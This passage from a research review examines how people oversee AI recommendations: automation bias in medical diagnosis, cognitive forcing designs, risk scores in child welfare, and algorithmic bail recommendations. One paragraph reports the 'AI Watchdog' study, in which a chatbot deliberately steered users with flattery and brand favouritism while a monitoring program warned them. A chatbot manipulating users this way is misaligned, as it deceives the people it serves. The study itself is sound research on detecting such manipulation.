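Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points and left overall accuracy about the same, but people did much better with no system on the meals the system got wrong. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure under-reliance, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The system was right on three meals in four. On those meals, people who saw its advice at once must have chosen the right ingredient about 72% of the time, and people with forcing about 67%. Forcing apparently lowered accuracy by about five points on the meals the system got right and raised it by 19 on the meals it got wrong. These effects nearly cancel out because the system was right three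 times as often as it was wrong.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the system was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. This was true when answers were scored on both identifying the ingredient to replace and choosing a correct replacement. When answers were scored only on identifying the ingredient, people who enjoy effortful thinking less improved almost as much (from 9% to 26%) as those who enjoy it more (from 8% to 29%).

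### A system that fails during the session

The meal system had a constant error rate, but a system in use can break down. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were more experienced.

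Participants first learned that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. They then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The system was right on nine sounds in the first block, then six, then five, then none. In the last block, the on-screen picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and answered again. They could replay the recording as often as they liked.

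Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who decided before seeing the recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The initial answers of those who decided first were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so they hadn't become worse at listening, but they gave up right answers after seeing wrong advice. Because there were only two possible answers and the system was always wrong, every switch to its answer was a mistake.

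The evidence that deciding first did harm is weaker than these percentages suggest. The gap is little more than one sound in ten, and a simple test on the published averages and spreads for the last block alone gives a p-value of about 0.09. The change in the gap across the four blocks was significant (p = 0.037), but the groups did about equally well over the whole session. The evidence that deciding first did not protect participants is much stronger.

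Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the system's decline when asked an open question afterwards, and 18 reported it when asked directly about changes. Average agreement with "I trust the system" fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the system had just been wrong ten times in a row. Participants who decided first also became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to doubt their own judgement instead of the system. If so, the past record did harm because it no longer reflected the system's accuracy.

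The system gave no reasons for its answers, so the study can't show whether an explanation would have exposed the failure. Errors were also harder to confirm than in the meal task. Someone who noticed the rice on a plate can see that the system missed it, but a physician who thinks they heard a murmur can only replay the same recording, and may not be sure enough to keep disagreeing with a system that has a good reputation.

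### Deciding first when the system is good

If the system is usually right, a reviewer who commits to an answer first may also resist good advice. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, compared clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own with clinicians who saw it afterwards. The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources and 87% for the AI alone. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The dermatology study in the last section also found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders, so none of these three clinical comparisons found an overall gain from deciding first.

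Having reviewers decide before they see the advice creates a record of what the advice changed. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, then saw the system's answer and could revise their own. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

The clinicians initially disagreed with the system in 499 cases. They accepted its answer in 395 of these, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, only 32% of final diagnoses were correct. Professors rejected the system's advice more often than residents did, but were right in only 11 of 26 rejections.

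In 33 of the 46 cases where a clinician changed a right answer to a wrong one on the second look, their first answer had agreed with the system's. A hospital that reviewed only disagreements would miss these 33 errors. The study had no group that saw the system's answer first, so it can't show whether committing to an answer before seeing the system's helped.

An increase in accuracy after reviewers see the advice is also weak evidence that they are thinking better. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) cite warnings from several studies that such gains may come from reviewers agreeing with the system more often, including when it is wrong.

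### Asking better questions, or just giving a warning

Reviewers can also be asked specific questions, instead of having their timing controlled. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people working on AI-assisted writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews. The AI produced a plan of the steps it would take and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a comparison group did neither.

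The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants found the "what if" question more helpful.

Requiring a written reply can also fail to help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example with flattery or by favouring a brand. When a second program monitoring the chatbot's messages displayed a warning at the moment of manipulation, people followed 53.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 71.7% without any warning. When people also had to reply to the warning in writing, there was no detectable benefit over no warning.

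Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The compliance rate also covers only manipulative recommendations, so it can't show whether the warning made people less likely to follow good advice too. Any study that measures only over-reliance has this problem, because a procedure that made people reject everything would get a perfect score.

### Evidence without a recommendation

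Another approach leaves out the recommendation and shows the evidence for and against every possible answer. Its proponents call it hypothesis-driven support because the reviewer picks a hypothesis and uses the system to examine it. Le, Miller and colleagues tested it in *Towards the New XAI* (2024) with 302 lay participants who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price.

The evidence came from a formula applied to each feature of the house, such as its age or location:

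weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | this answer) / P(feature | any other answer) ]

The fraction is the same kind of factor the radiologist used earlier to update the odds that a mark was right. If old houses are three times as common in the low price band as in the other two combined, age has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "low". A negative weight counts against an answer. The model treats features as independent, so their weights can be added.

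One group saw the system's prediction and the weights for that prediction. A second group saw the same weights but not the prediction. A third saw the weights for all three prices but no prediction. Each person judged 12 houses, and the system was wrong about six of them.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
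| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between how likely people thought an answer was and whether it was right, so it penalises confident mistakes. People who saw the evidence for every answer had significantly better scores than either other group and took no longer. In the groups that saw no prediction, over-reliance means only that people gave the same wrong answer as the system.

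The advantage of showing all the evidence probably depends on how often the system is wrong. Compared with showing the prediction, it cut agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and agreement with right ones by 6.6. If those effects stayed the same and every avoided error became a right answer, the gains and losses would balance when the system was right 76% of the time. If the system was right 90% of the time, people would give about four fewer right answers per 100. With three price bands, some avoided errors would become other errors, so the actual break-even point is probably below 76%.

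A careful participant could also work out the hidden prediction, because the three price bands were equally common in the data and the system's answer was therefore the one with the largest total weight. When Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices, those with all the evidence drew on it more than the others did and noticed when two answers had similar support. But for one house the weights strongly favoured the medium price, and everyone chose it although the right answer was high. Evidence from a system that has misjudged a case can therefore mislead people, just as a recommendation can.

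### Nudges for physicians using ChatGPT

A research group at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran two trials on physicians who could consult a language model. The earlier one, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured the harm from bad advice. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the physicians could consult correct advice from GPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases.

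Physicians who were given correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment, so the training evidently didn't fully protect physicians from the errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

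*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial that added a nudge. Seventy-two physicians in two groups judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and both groups got flawed advice on three. As the nudge, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

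According to the protocol registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and a program averaged the ratings to set the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The published abstract doesn't report separate results for cases with right and wrong advice, so the gain could have come from catching more errors, using good advice more, or both.

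These physicians also received more than a "nudge." Unlike a 30-second wait, the light gave them new information about whether a recommendation was right, because three models had checked it. The light may be less useful in practice than in the trial, since the researchers planted the errors, and a model may spot a planted error more easily than one it would have made itself. If all three models made the same mistake about a disease, the light could be green for wrong advice. The trial also combined the light with the accuracy figure, so it can't show which of them helped.

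### Independent judgements with a tie-breaker

In the hybrid confirmation tree, described in an earlier section, the system does not influence the reviewer, because a second person settles any disagreement between them. Berger and colleagues tested the tree on more than 41,000 recorded decisions from ten experiments. For every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without advice, they calculated what the tree would have decided.

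The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points and 4.45 points overall. Some of the experiments also included groups that saw explanations, 16 in all. The tree was clearly more accurate than 11 of these groups, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. Those three were all in the study of fake hotel reviews, where people's accuracy was close to chance, which made them poor tie-breakers.

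As with the other procedures, the average combines a gain and a loss. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice when the system was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when the system was wrong. At those rates, the tree is more accurate overall if the system is right more than about 53% of the time. The tree suits a hospital with a reliable system but gives little protection if the system fails.

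The tree also needs more staff, because a second person had to decide 22% of the book review cases and 49% of the deception detection cases. Berger and colleagues propose giving this role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases. In their simulations, accuracy was 17 points higher when a weak first reviewer was paired with a strong tie-breaker than when the weak reviewer was given advice. With a weak tie-breaker, results were slightly worse than with advice, regardless of the first reviewer's level.

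These are recombined decisions, not records of people using the tree. In actual use, a second reviewer who knows that a case is disputed might take more care, or might guess that the system disagreed with a colleague and side with the system.

### Which of the four options the experiments tested

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accepting and overriding.

In these decision tasks, no participant could correct an input and run the system again, which would be amending in the fuller sense. The writing experiment came closest, because participants could give the AI follow-up instructions after reviewing its draft.

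None of the experiments in this section let a reviewer choose to escalate a case. The confirmation tree escalates every disagreement automatically, so it tests the value of a second opinion but not whether reviewers know when they need one. The fraud experiment in the last section let analysts escalate orders, but it varied what they saw on the screen, not the review procedure.

None of the participants could halt the system either. The heart-sounds study tested whether people notice that the system has failed, which they must do before they can decide to halt it. Most participants did not notice. They could answer only "normal" or "abnormal", so it is unknown what the few who noticed would have done if they could have halted the system.

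A simple count might have noticed for them. Suppose a physician is right about 75% of heart sounds alone, the system is right about 96%, and their errors are unrelated. They should disagree on about 27% of sounds:

0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.27

If the system is always wrong, it disagrees with the physician whenever the physician is right, which is 75% of the time. Seven or more disagreements in ten sounds would be likely with the broken system, but would happen less than 1% of the time with the working one. The hospital could see the change without knowing any of the right answers, but it would still have to find out whether the system, the physician or the mix of patients was responsible.

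This count is possible only if the physician records an answer before seeing the advice. Having physicians decide first may therefore be worth the extra time to monitor the system, even where it doesn't improve the decision in that case.

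## Observing and interviewing reviewers as they reason

Most of the experiments so far recorded what people decided but not how they reached the decision. Someone who follows a wrong recommendation may have read the explanation and found it convincing, or may never have looked at it. To tell these apart, some researchers sit beside people at work, record their meetings or ask them to think aloud as they decide.

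### Three routes to an override

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. The other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography.

Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then the same 16 with the system's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was a set of LIME weights, shown as a bar chart or as coloured words. For the other eight, it was two similar cases from the training data, each with the system's prediction and the true answer.

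Participants overrode the system for three reasons. Some already had a firm view of the answer. One knew that truck drivers can earn good money and ignored the prediction for a truck driver. Others found a fault in the explanation. One participant, reading about an "adjunct clinical lecturer", noticed that the system had picked up "university" but not "adjunct", and took this as a sign that "professor" was wrong. Others saw evidence that the system was unreliable on this kind of case, such as wrong predictions for both of the similar cases.

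People without a firm view looked harder at the explanation, and usually followed the system if they found nothing wrong with the explanation or couldn't make sense of it. Feature weights also seemed to weaken people's own views. One participant scanned the coloured words instead of reading the biography, and another complained that the colours made them "think less". In ten biography cases with feature weights, people gave up a right answer to follow a wrong prediction, and in four of these they had disagreed with the explanation.

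Finding a fault in an explanation can also lead people to give up a correct answer. When explanations showed feature weights, people abandoned six answers that they and the system had both got right, mostly because they objected to a detail such as the size of one weight. This never happened when explanations showed similar cases.

### Why similar cases exposed more errors

Adding up Chen and colleagues' counts for the two tasks gives:

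| Explanation | System's prediction | Cases | Right alone | Right with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Right | 130 | 95 | 114 |
| Feature weights | Wrong | 78 | 31 | 16 |
| Similar cases | Right | 130 | 88 | 114 |
| Similar cases | Wrong | 78 | 38 | 34 |

When shown feature weights, people gained 19 right answers when the system was right and lost 15 when it was wrong. When shown similar cases, they gained 26 and lost four.

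The advantage came almost entirely from displays where the system had been wrong about both of the similar cases shown. This happened in 23 of the 78 cases where the system's prediction was wrong. People got 20 of these 23 right, up from 15 when working alone. In the other 55, their right answers fell from 23 to 14, so similar cases misled them much as feature weights did. When the system's prediction was right, it had never misjudged both examples, so two visible errors were a very reliable warning that the prediction was wrong.

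The useful part of this explanation was therefore a very small record of how the system had done on the cases most like this one. The fraud analysts in an earlier section asked for something similar. Chen and colleagues use the same idea to explain why an earlier study by Wang and Yin, which showed only examples that the system had predicted correctly, found no benefit from them.

The benefit looked larger in the study than it would be in normal use, because the researchers deliberately chose cases so that the AI was right only 62.5% of the time. People who were shown similar cases were right about 71% of the time. The two systems were normally right 80.8% of the time for incomes and 75.4% for biographies. If people handled right and wrong predictions as they did in the study, their accuracy at those normal rates would be 80.7% and 75.8%, about the same as the systems alone.

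People also often misjudged which explanation helped them more. Ten preferred similar cases and eleven preferred feature weights, but seven of those eleven had done better with similar cases.

### Radiologists with tools that gave no reasons

Many tools in use give no explanation. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months observing radiologists in three radiology departments of a large American hospital as they made more than 1,000 diagnoses, with and without AI tools. When radiologists used a tool, they formed their own judgement first and then clicked to see its result, which usually differed from theirs.

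Only the radiologists in the lung department regularly changed their judgements. Their tool circled possible nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans. When it circled a spot that a radiologist hadn't marked, the radiologist zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring slices and looked at older scans. One radiologist, whom the researchers call Dr. T, checked three unexpected circles this way, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis.

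The breast department's tool also marked places on an image, but radiologists there mostly dismissed the marks after a quick look. Each radiologist evaluated over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each case, and the tool marked many harmless calcium deposits. Their hardest question was usually whether a visible spot was malignant, and a mark on the spot gave them no further information about that.

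The third department estimated the maturity of children's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a book of standard images, one for each year of age. The tool gave ages in years and months, and radiologists couldn't see where the extra precision came from. Dr. D judged one child's bone age to be between 8 and 9, then saw that the tool's estimate was close to 10. She compared the X-ray with the book again, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

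A circle on a CT scan works as a partial explanation because it shows the radiologist where to look for more evidence. A bone age of 11 years and 8 months doesn't direct them to any part of the image. Lebovitz and colleagues learned that the bone-age algorithm could produce heat maps, but the hospital had not installed them. A heat map might have shown whether the tool used the wrist bones, which the radiologists kept asking, but it wouldn't have shown Dr. D which age was right.

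Doctors can use AI information for more than accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, followed six intensive-care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud about four difficult cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Different displays showed the patient's unusual features, a risk score, what other clinicians had done for similar patients, or a recommended treatment. Physicians used them to resolve contradictions in the evidence, consider alternatives and settle on a plan. Counting accepted recommendations would miss most of this. However, the study can't show which display led to better treatment, because there were only five or six decisions per case for each display.

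### Which scores child welfare workers ignored

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child welfare workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a system that used 460 pieces of administrative data to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It showed the result as a score from 1 to 20, without reasons.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of discussions about 207 reports. The county had randomly given some teams access to the risk score. These teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a first decision before looking at the score.

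The workers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One team that couldn't decide whether to investigate looked up the score, found an 8 and learned nothing from it. Another worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children with each score were removed from home, but the workers never discussed those figures. Fewer than 5% of children with scores below 9 were removed, so an 8 was a fairly clear sign of a low risk of removal, the outcome the system predicted. Even at a score of 20, only 35% were removed.

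Workers did notice very high and very low scores. If the score agreed with their decision, they accepted it and moved on, and no transcript contains a criticism of a score that agreed. If it disagreed, they usually kept their decision and looked for reasons why the score was wrong:

- It relied too much on the family's past. One team took no action on a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.
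- It gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking.
- It lacked context, such as the fact that a social worker was already helping the family.

The system gave no local explanations, so the workers made up their own. Some were correct, since the workers had learned in training that the score didn't take the new report into account. But several workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, when the system didn't use criminal records. When a team decided that a score was high "probably because of the alcohol", nobody could check. With a feature attribution, the workers could have corrected the mistake about criminal records and tested the guess about alcohol.

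Eiermann and colleagues found no association between the scores and the teams' decisions, which fits their account of workers ignoring the scores or explaining them away. But one would expect some association even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the teams read the family's history too. The new report probably mattered much more to the teams than the history did.

### How screeners learned to predict the score

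Workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had used a similar tool for about five years when researchers visited in 2021. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. A companion study by Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, examines workers' practices, their difficulties with such tools and the support they want.

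The workers based their understanding of the tool on the scores it gave to families they knew about. One caseworker was reviewing a family with several earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public mental health and related services. She predicted a high score before running the tool, and it returned a 20. She still wanted to close the report, because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have been pointless.

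Nine of the 13 workers thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies, and too low if they had little. One said that being on welfare raised a family's score. This was at best out of date, since the version in use since 2018 didn't include welfare records. The county had also reported that receiving benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families. But one supervisor pointed out that families on welfare may still score higher because they appear more often in other public records. A worker can therefore be right about which families get high scores but wrong about why. An attribution chart with no bar for welfare would show the worker that the tool doesn't use welfare records, but families on welfare could still tend to score higher.

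This kind of experience taught workers what raises a score, but they rarely know what later happened to enough families to judge whether a high score is too high. A score is too high only if fewer of the families who receive it go on to have the predicted outcome than the score implies.

Workers could sometimes override a score without thinking it was wrong, because the tool predicted removal from home within two years and they wanted to know whether the child was safe now. They asked whether there was food in the fridge and sheets on the children's beds. In one case, the tool gave a low risk score to a girl whose mother was allegedly withholding her psychiatric medicine. The caseworker planned to override it because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

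### One report from score to decision

Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in Douglas County where a high score changed the team's decision. In one of them, the discussion went as follows:

1. The team read a report alleging physical abuse. It lacked crucial information, and the child had cuts that could have come from scratching.
2. They decided to take no further action.
3. They opened the score, which was 16.
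4. One worker returned to the cuts, pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse, and urged the others to reconsider.
5. The team reversed its decision and sent the report for investigation.

The score of 16 contained no information about the cuts, because the system hadn't used the new report, but it led the team to take more seriously a doubt that the evidence had already raised. This was reasonable if the score came from benefit records the team hadn't seen, since it was then new evidence about the family. If it came from the earlier child welfare reports they had just read, they risked counting the same history twice, an error called correlation neglect. A list of the features behind the score would have helped them tell which was the case.

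In the other report, which alleged sexual abuse, the team first planned no action because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, one worker felt uncomfortable with that plan. The team contacted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed combining the report with it, which was closer to escalating than to overriding.

### What observation leaves uncertain

These studies are small and cover particular groups. Most of Chen and colleagues' participants had technical backgrounds, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. The radiologists came from one hospital and the child welfare workers from two counties, and both groups knew that researchers were watching.

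The researchers' instructions can also change what people pay attention to. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes think-aloud sessions used to test a fact-checking experiment, in which participants judged whether claims were true. In the first three sessions, participants often read the evidence and passed over the system's decision and explanation. The researchers then told participants to decide whether to rely on the system, and the next two participants paid more attention to it. Experiments that ask people to judge an AI's advice may therefore overstate how much people would use an explanation when they only want the right answer.

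The reasons reviewers give for a decision may not be the ones that led them to it. Douglas County workers said they distrusted the score because it relied on old records, but they criticised it only when it disagreed with them. The same objection applied when it agreed, so they may have been justifying decisions they had already made. In Allegheny County, researchers asked workers in 2021 for their thoughts on statistics about decisions from 2016 to 2018, most of which were made with a version of the tool that the county had already replaced. People's opinions of explanations also may not show how the explanations affect their decisions. In the nurse scheduling study, Rollwagen and colleagues found that participants who thought the system explained itself well also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.71), but adding explanations didn't change how many suggestions people accepted.

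None of the studies of people at work could establish whether the final decisions were right. Lebovitz and colleagues had no data on long-term health outcomes, so the lung radiologists' changes may not have been improvements, and the breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of the tool's marks. In one breast case, a radiologist called a patient back because of a spot that the tool had not marked. After more imaging, a colleague agreed with the tool and judged the spot benign, but nobody can be sure it was without the patient's later history. In child welfare, even a complete history might not settle the question, because an investigation can itself make the agency more likely to remove the child.

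## Records and field experiments from deployed systems

Deployed systems leave records of what reviewers decided and sometimes of what happened afterwards. Researchers have used these records and one large randomised trial to study child welfare offices and bail courts in the United States. Reviewers in the child welfare offices saw a score without reasons, while bail judges in one city saw the score and every fact behind it. None of these studies compared reviewers who had an explanation with reviewers who didn't, so they mainly show how people use a system's output when making real decisions.

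### A software fault in Allegheny County

Between August 2016 and December 2017, the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sometimes showed workers the wrong score because some database queries returned zero for facts about a family when the true value was higher. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had decided about 11,802 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to change how the county's rules treated a report.

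The tool gave each report a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, it also flagged the report for mandatory investigation. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report without investigating. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but 57% of those flagged because of a fault. They handled scores that were too low even better. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

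The workers saw no explanation of the score, but they could still open the original records, which were correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the records and this earlier experience both helped.

This doesn't mean that workers noticed anything wrong with the tool, because someone who read the records, listened to the call and ignored the score would produce the same pattern. The correct score summarises those same records. After the tool arrived, the share of reports workers investigated, among those that would have deserved a flag, rose from 58% to 71%. But after deployment this rate was about the same whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, so the displayed score can't easily account for the increase. Perhaps the tool's arrival made workers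 pay more attention to family history in general.

Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they investigated over-scored reports about as often as correctly scored ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found a different pattern among Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing calculation mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but followed mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

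An explanation might have exposed the Allegheny fault. If the screen had listed "no earlier reports" for a family with six, a worker who knew the family would probably have told someone. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is possible, but they also think workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, which would have removed the safeguard that worked.

### Overrides and racial disparity

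In the same county, Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions up to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. Before the county adopted the tool, the gap was 11.3 points.

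Workers did not reach the smaller gap by following the tool except where it widened the disparity. From the published totals, they departed from the hypothetical policy for more than a third of children in both groups:

| Workers' departure from the score-only policy | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Closed a report the policy would have investigated | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Investigated a report the policy would have closed | about 13% | about 19.5% |

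Some of these departures may not have been overrides. Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores, but for most of the period workers saw the faulty ones, so a worker who followed a wrong score would appear in the data to have disagreed with the tool.

The policy would also have been more accurate than workers on the measure Cheng and colleagues used, at 51.0% against 46.5%. An investigation counted as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and closing a report counted as correct if neither happened. A coin toss would score 50% on this measure, so neither result is impressive. Workers also told the researchers that they were trying to judge whether the child was safe now, which is different from predicting these later outcomes. A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that decisions were better either, because nobody knows how much of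 the original gap reflected real differences in need.

### A randomised trial with hospital records

A trial in a large Colorado county avoided some of these problems by measuring children's health. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned households to have a risk score available or not when a team discussed a report about them. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, and the researchers linked its data to statewide hospital records.

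Teams of about five workers read out the allegation, then looked up a model's score from 1 to 20. They knew what kind of information the model used, and nearly all of it was in records they could check. They got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available.

| Outcome | Change with the score available | p-value |
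|---|---|---|
| Combined index of hospital-recorded harm | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | −21% (from 0.166) | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions per child | −13% (from 0.543) | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the harm index | −60% (from 1.5% of children) | 0.004 |

This is the best evidence in the field that a score can help reviewers, but it is weaker than the headline figure of 21% suggests. None of the index's six components was significant at the 5% level in the full sample. Grimon and Mills had specified the components in advance, but not how to combine them, and had not registered the analysis of the worst 1%. Two other results support the finding. All six components improved, and children whose teams tried to see a score but couldn't because of a temporary failure did about as well as the control group.

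Teams with the score investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthier than teams without it, but this improvement did not come from following the score. Both groups investigated about the same share of reports, roughly 30%, and teams with the score were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Grimon and Mills infer from the discussion notes that a quick summary of the family's past let workers pay more attention to other things, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report.

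If so, a longer explanation might not have helped. Listing the past events behind each score could have drawn workers back to the history that the score had let them deal with quickly. It could also have helped them see that the score added nothing new about the current allegation, though they already knew this from training.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone. This estimate is less secure than the trial's direct comparisons, because the algorithm did not decide cases for any group of families. The findings on race are also uncertain, because the whole sample included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-median scores, access to the tool greatly reduced the excess rate at which workers investigated Black families.

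### A score that only morning teams could see

A second county in the western United States introduced a similar tool in December 2021, but a technical limit let only teams meeting in the morning see its output. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this accident to estimate the tool's effect. The screen showed a score, a colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high", but no reasons for the score.

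Haim and Vaithianathan report small effects, mostly on low-risk reports. Teams investigated fewer of these and sent more of the rest to a less intrusive kind of assessment. The effects faded over time, although teams consulted the tool more often. They suggest that workers had either learned from the tool or learned to disregard it.

This evidence is weak. The natural comparison would be between the changes in morning and afternoon decisions after deployment, but unreliable timestamps kept the researchers from labeling earlier decisions as morning or afternoon. After deployment, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same, so the sessions may have differed in ways unrelated to the tool. The estimated reduction for low-risk reports also shrank from about 14 percentage points to 9 as the researchers added controls. One table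 shows that families were reported again within two years at a lower rate where teams used the tool, but another shows a higher rate. Vaithianathan helped develop the tool in the Colorado trial, so an independent study would be useful.

Teams were more likely to investigate a report when its risk was just high enough to turn the label from orange to red, although reports just below that threshold carried almost the same risk. The other colour changes did not clearly make investigation more likely.

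### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention based on the risk that the defendant would be arrested again or fail to appear in court.

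These judges had something close to a full explanation. The report they received showed two risk scores from 1 to 6, the recommendation and every fact the algorithm used, such as the defendant's number of prior arrests. Each fact added a fixed number of points, and the judges had training in the scoring system, so they could work out a score themselves. The report also contained facts the algorithm didn't use, including a description of the charges and notes from a pretrial officer.

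Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. To find out whether these overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues had to account for missing outcomes, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them (20%) go on to commit misconduct. The fair comparison is with the 80 defendants the algorithm scores as lowest risk, because a judge shouldn't look worse just for releasing more people. If the judge released only 70 of those lowest-risk defendants, and 12 of the 70 committed misconduct, the rate for all 80 could be anywhere from 15% to 27.5%, depending on what the ten detained defendants would have done if released. The judge's 20% could therefore be better or worse than the algorithm's rate.

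With the real data, this reasoning shows only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using how the court assigned cases. Which judge a defendant got depended on the shift and was otherwise close to random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among the lower-risk defendants, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 14% and judges who release 90% see 16%. Extending this trend to 100% gives an estimated rate of 18% if everyone in the group were released. The judge in the example, at 20%, would then be 2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

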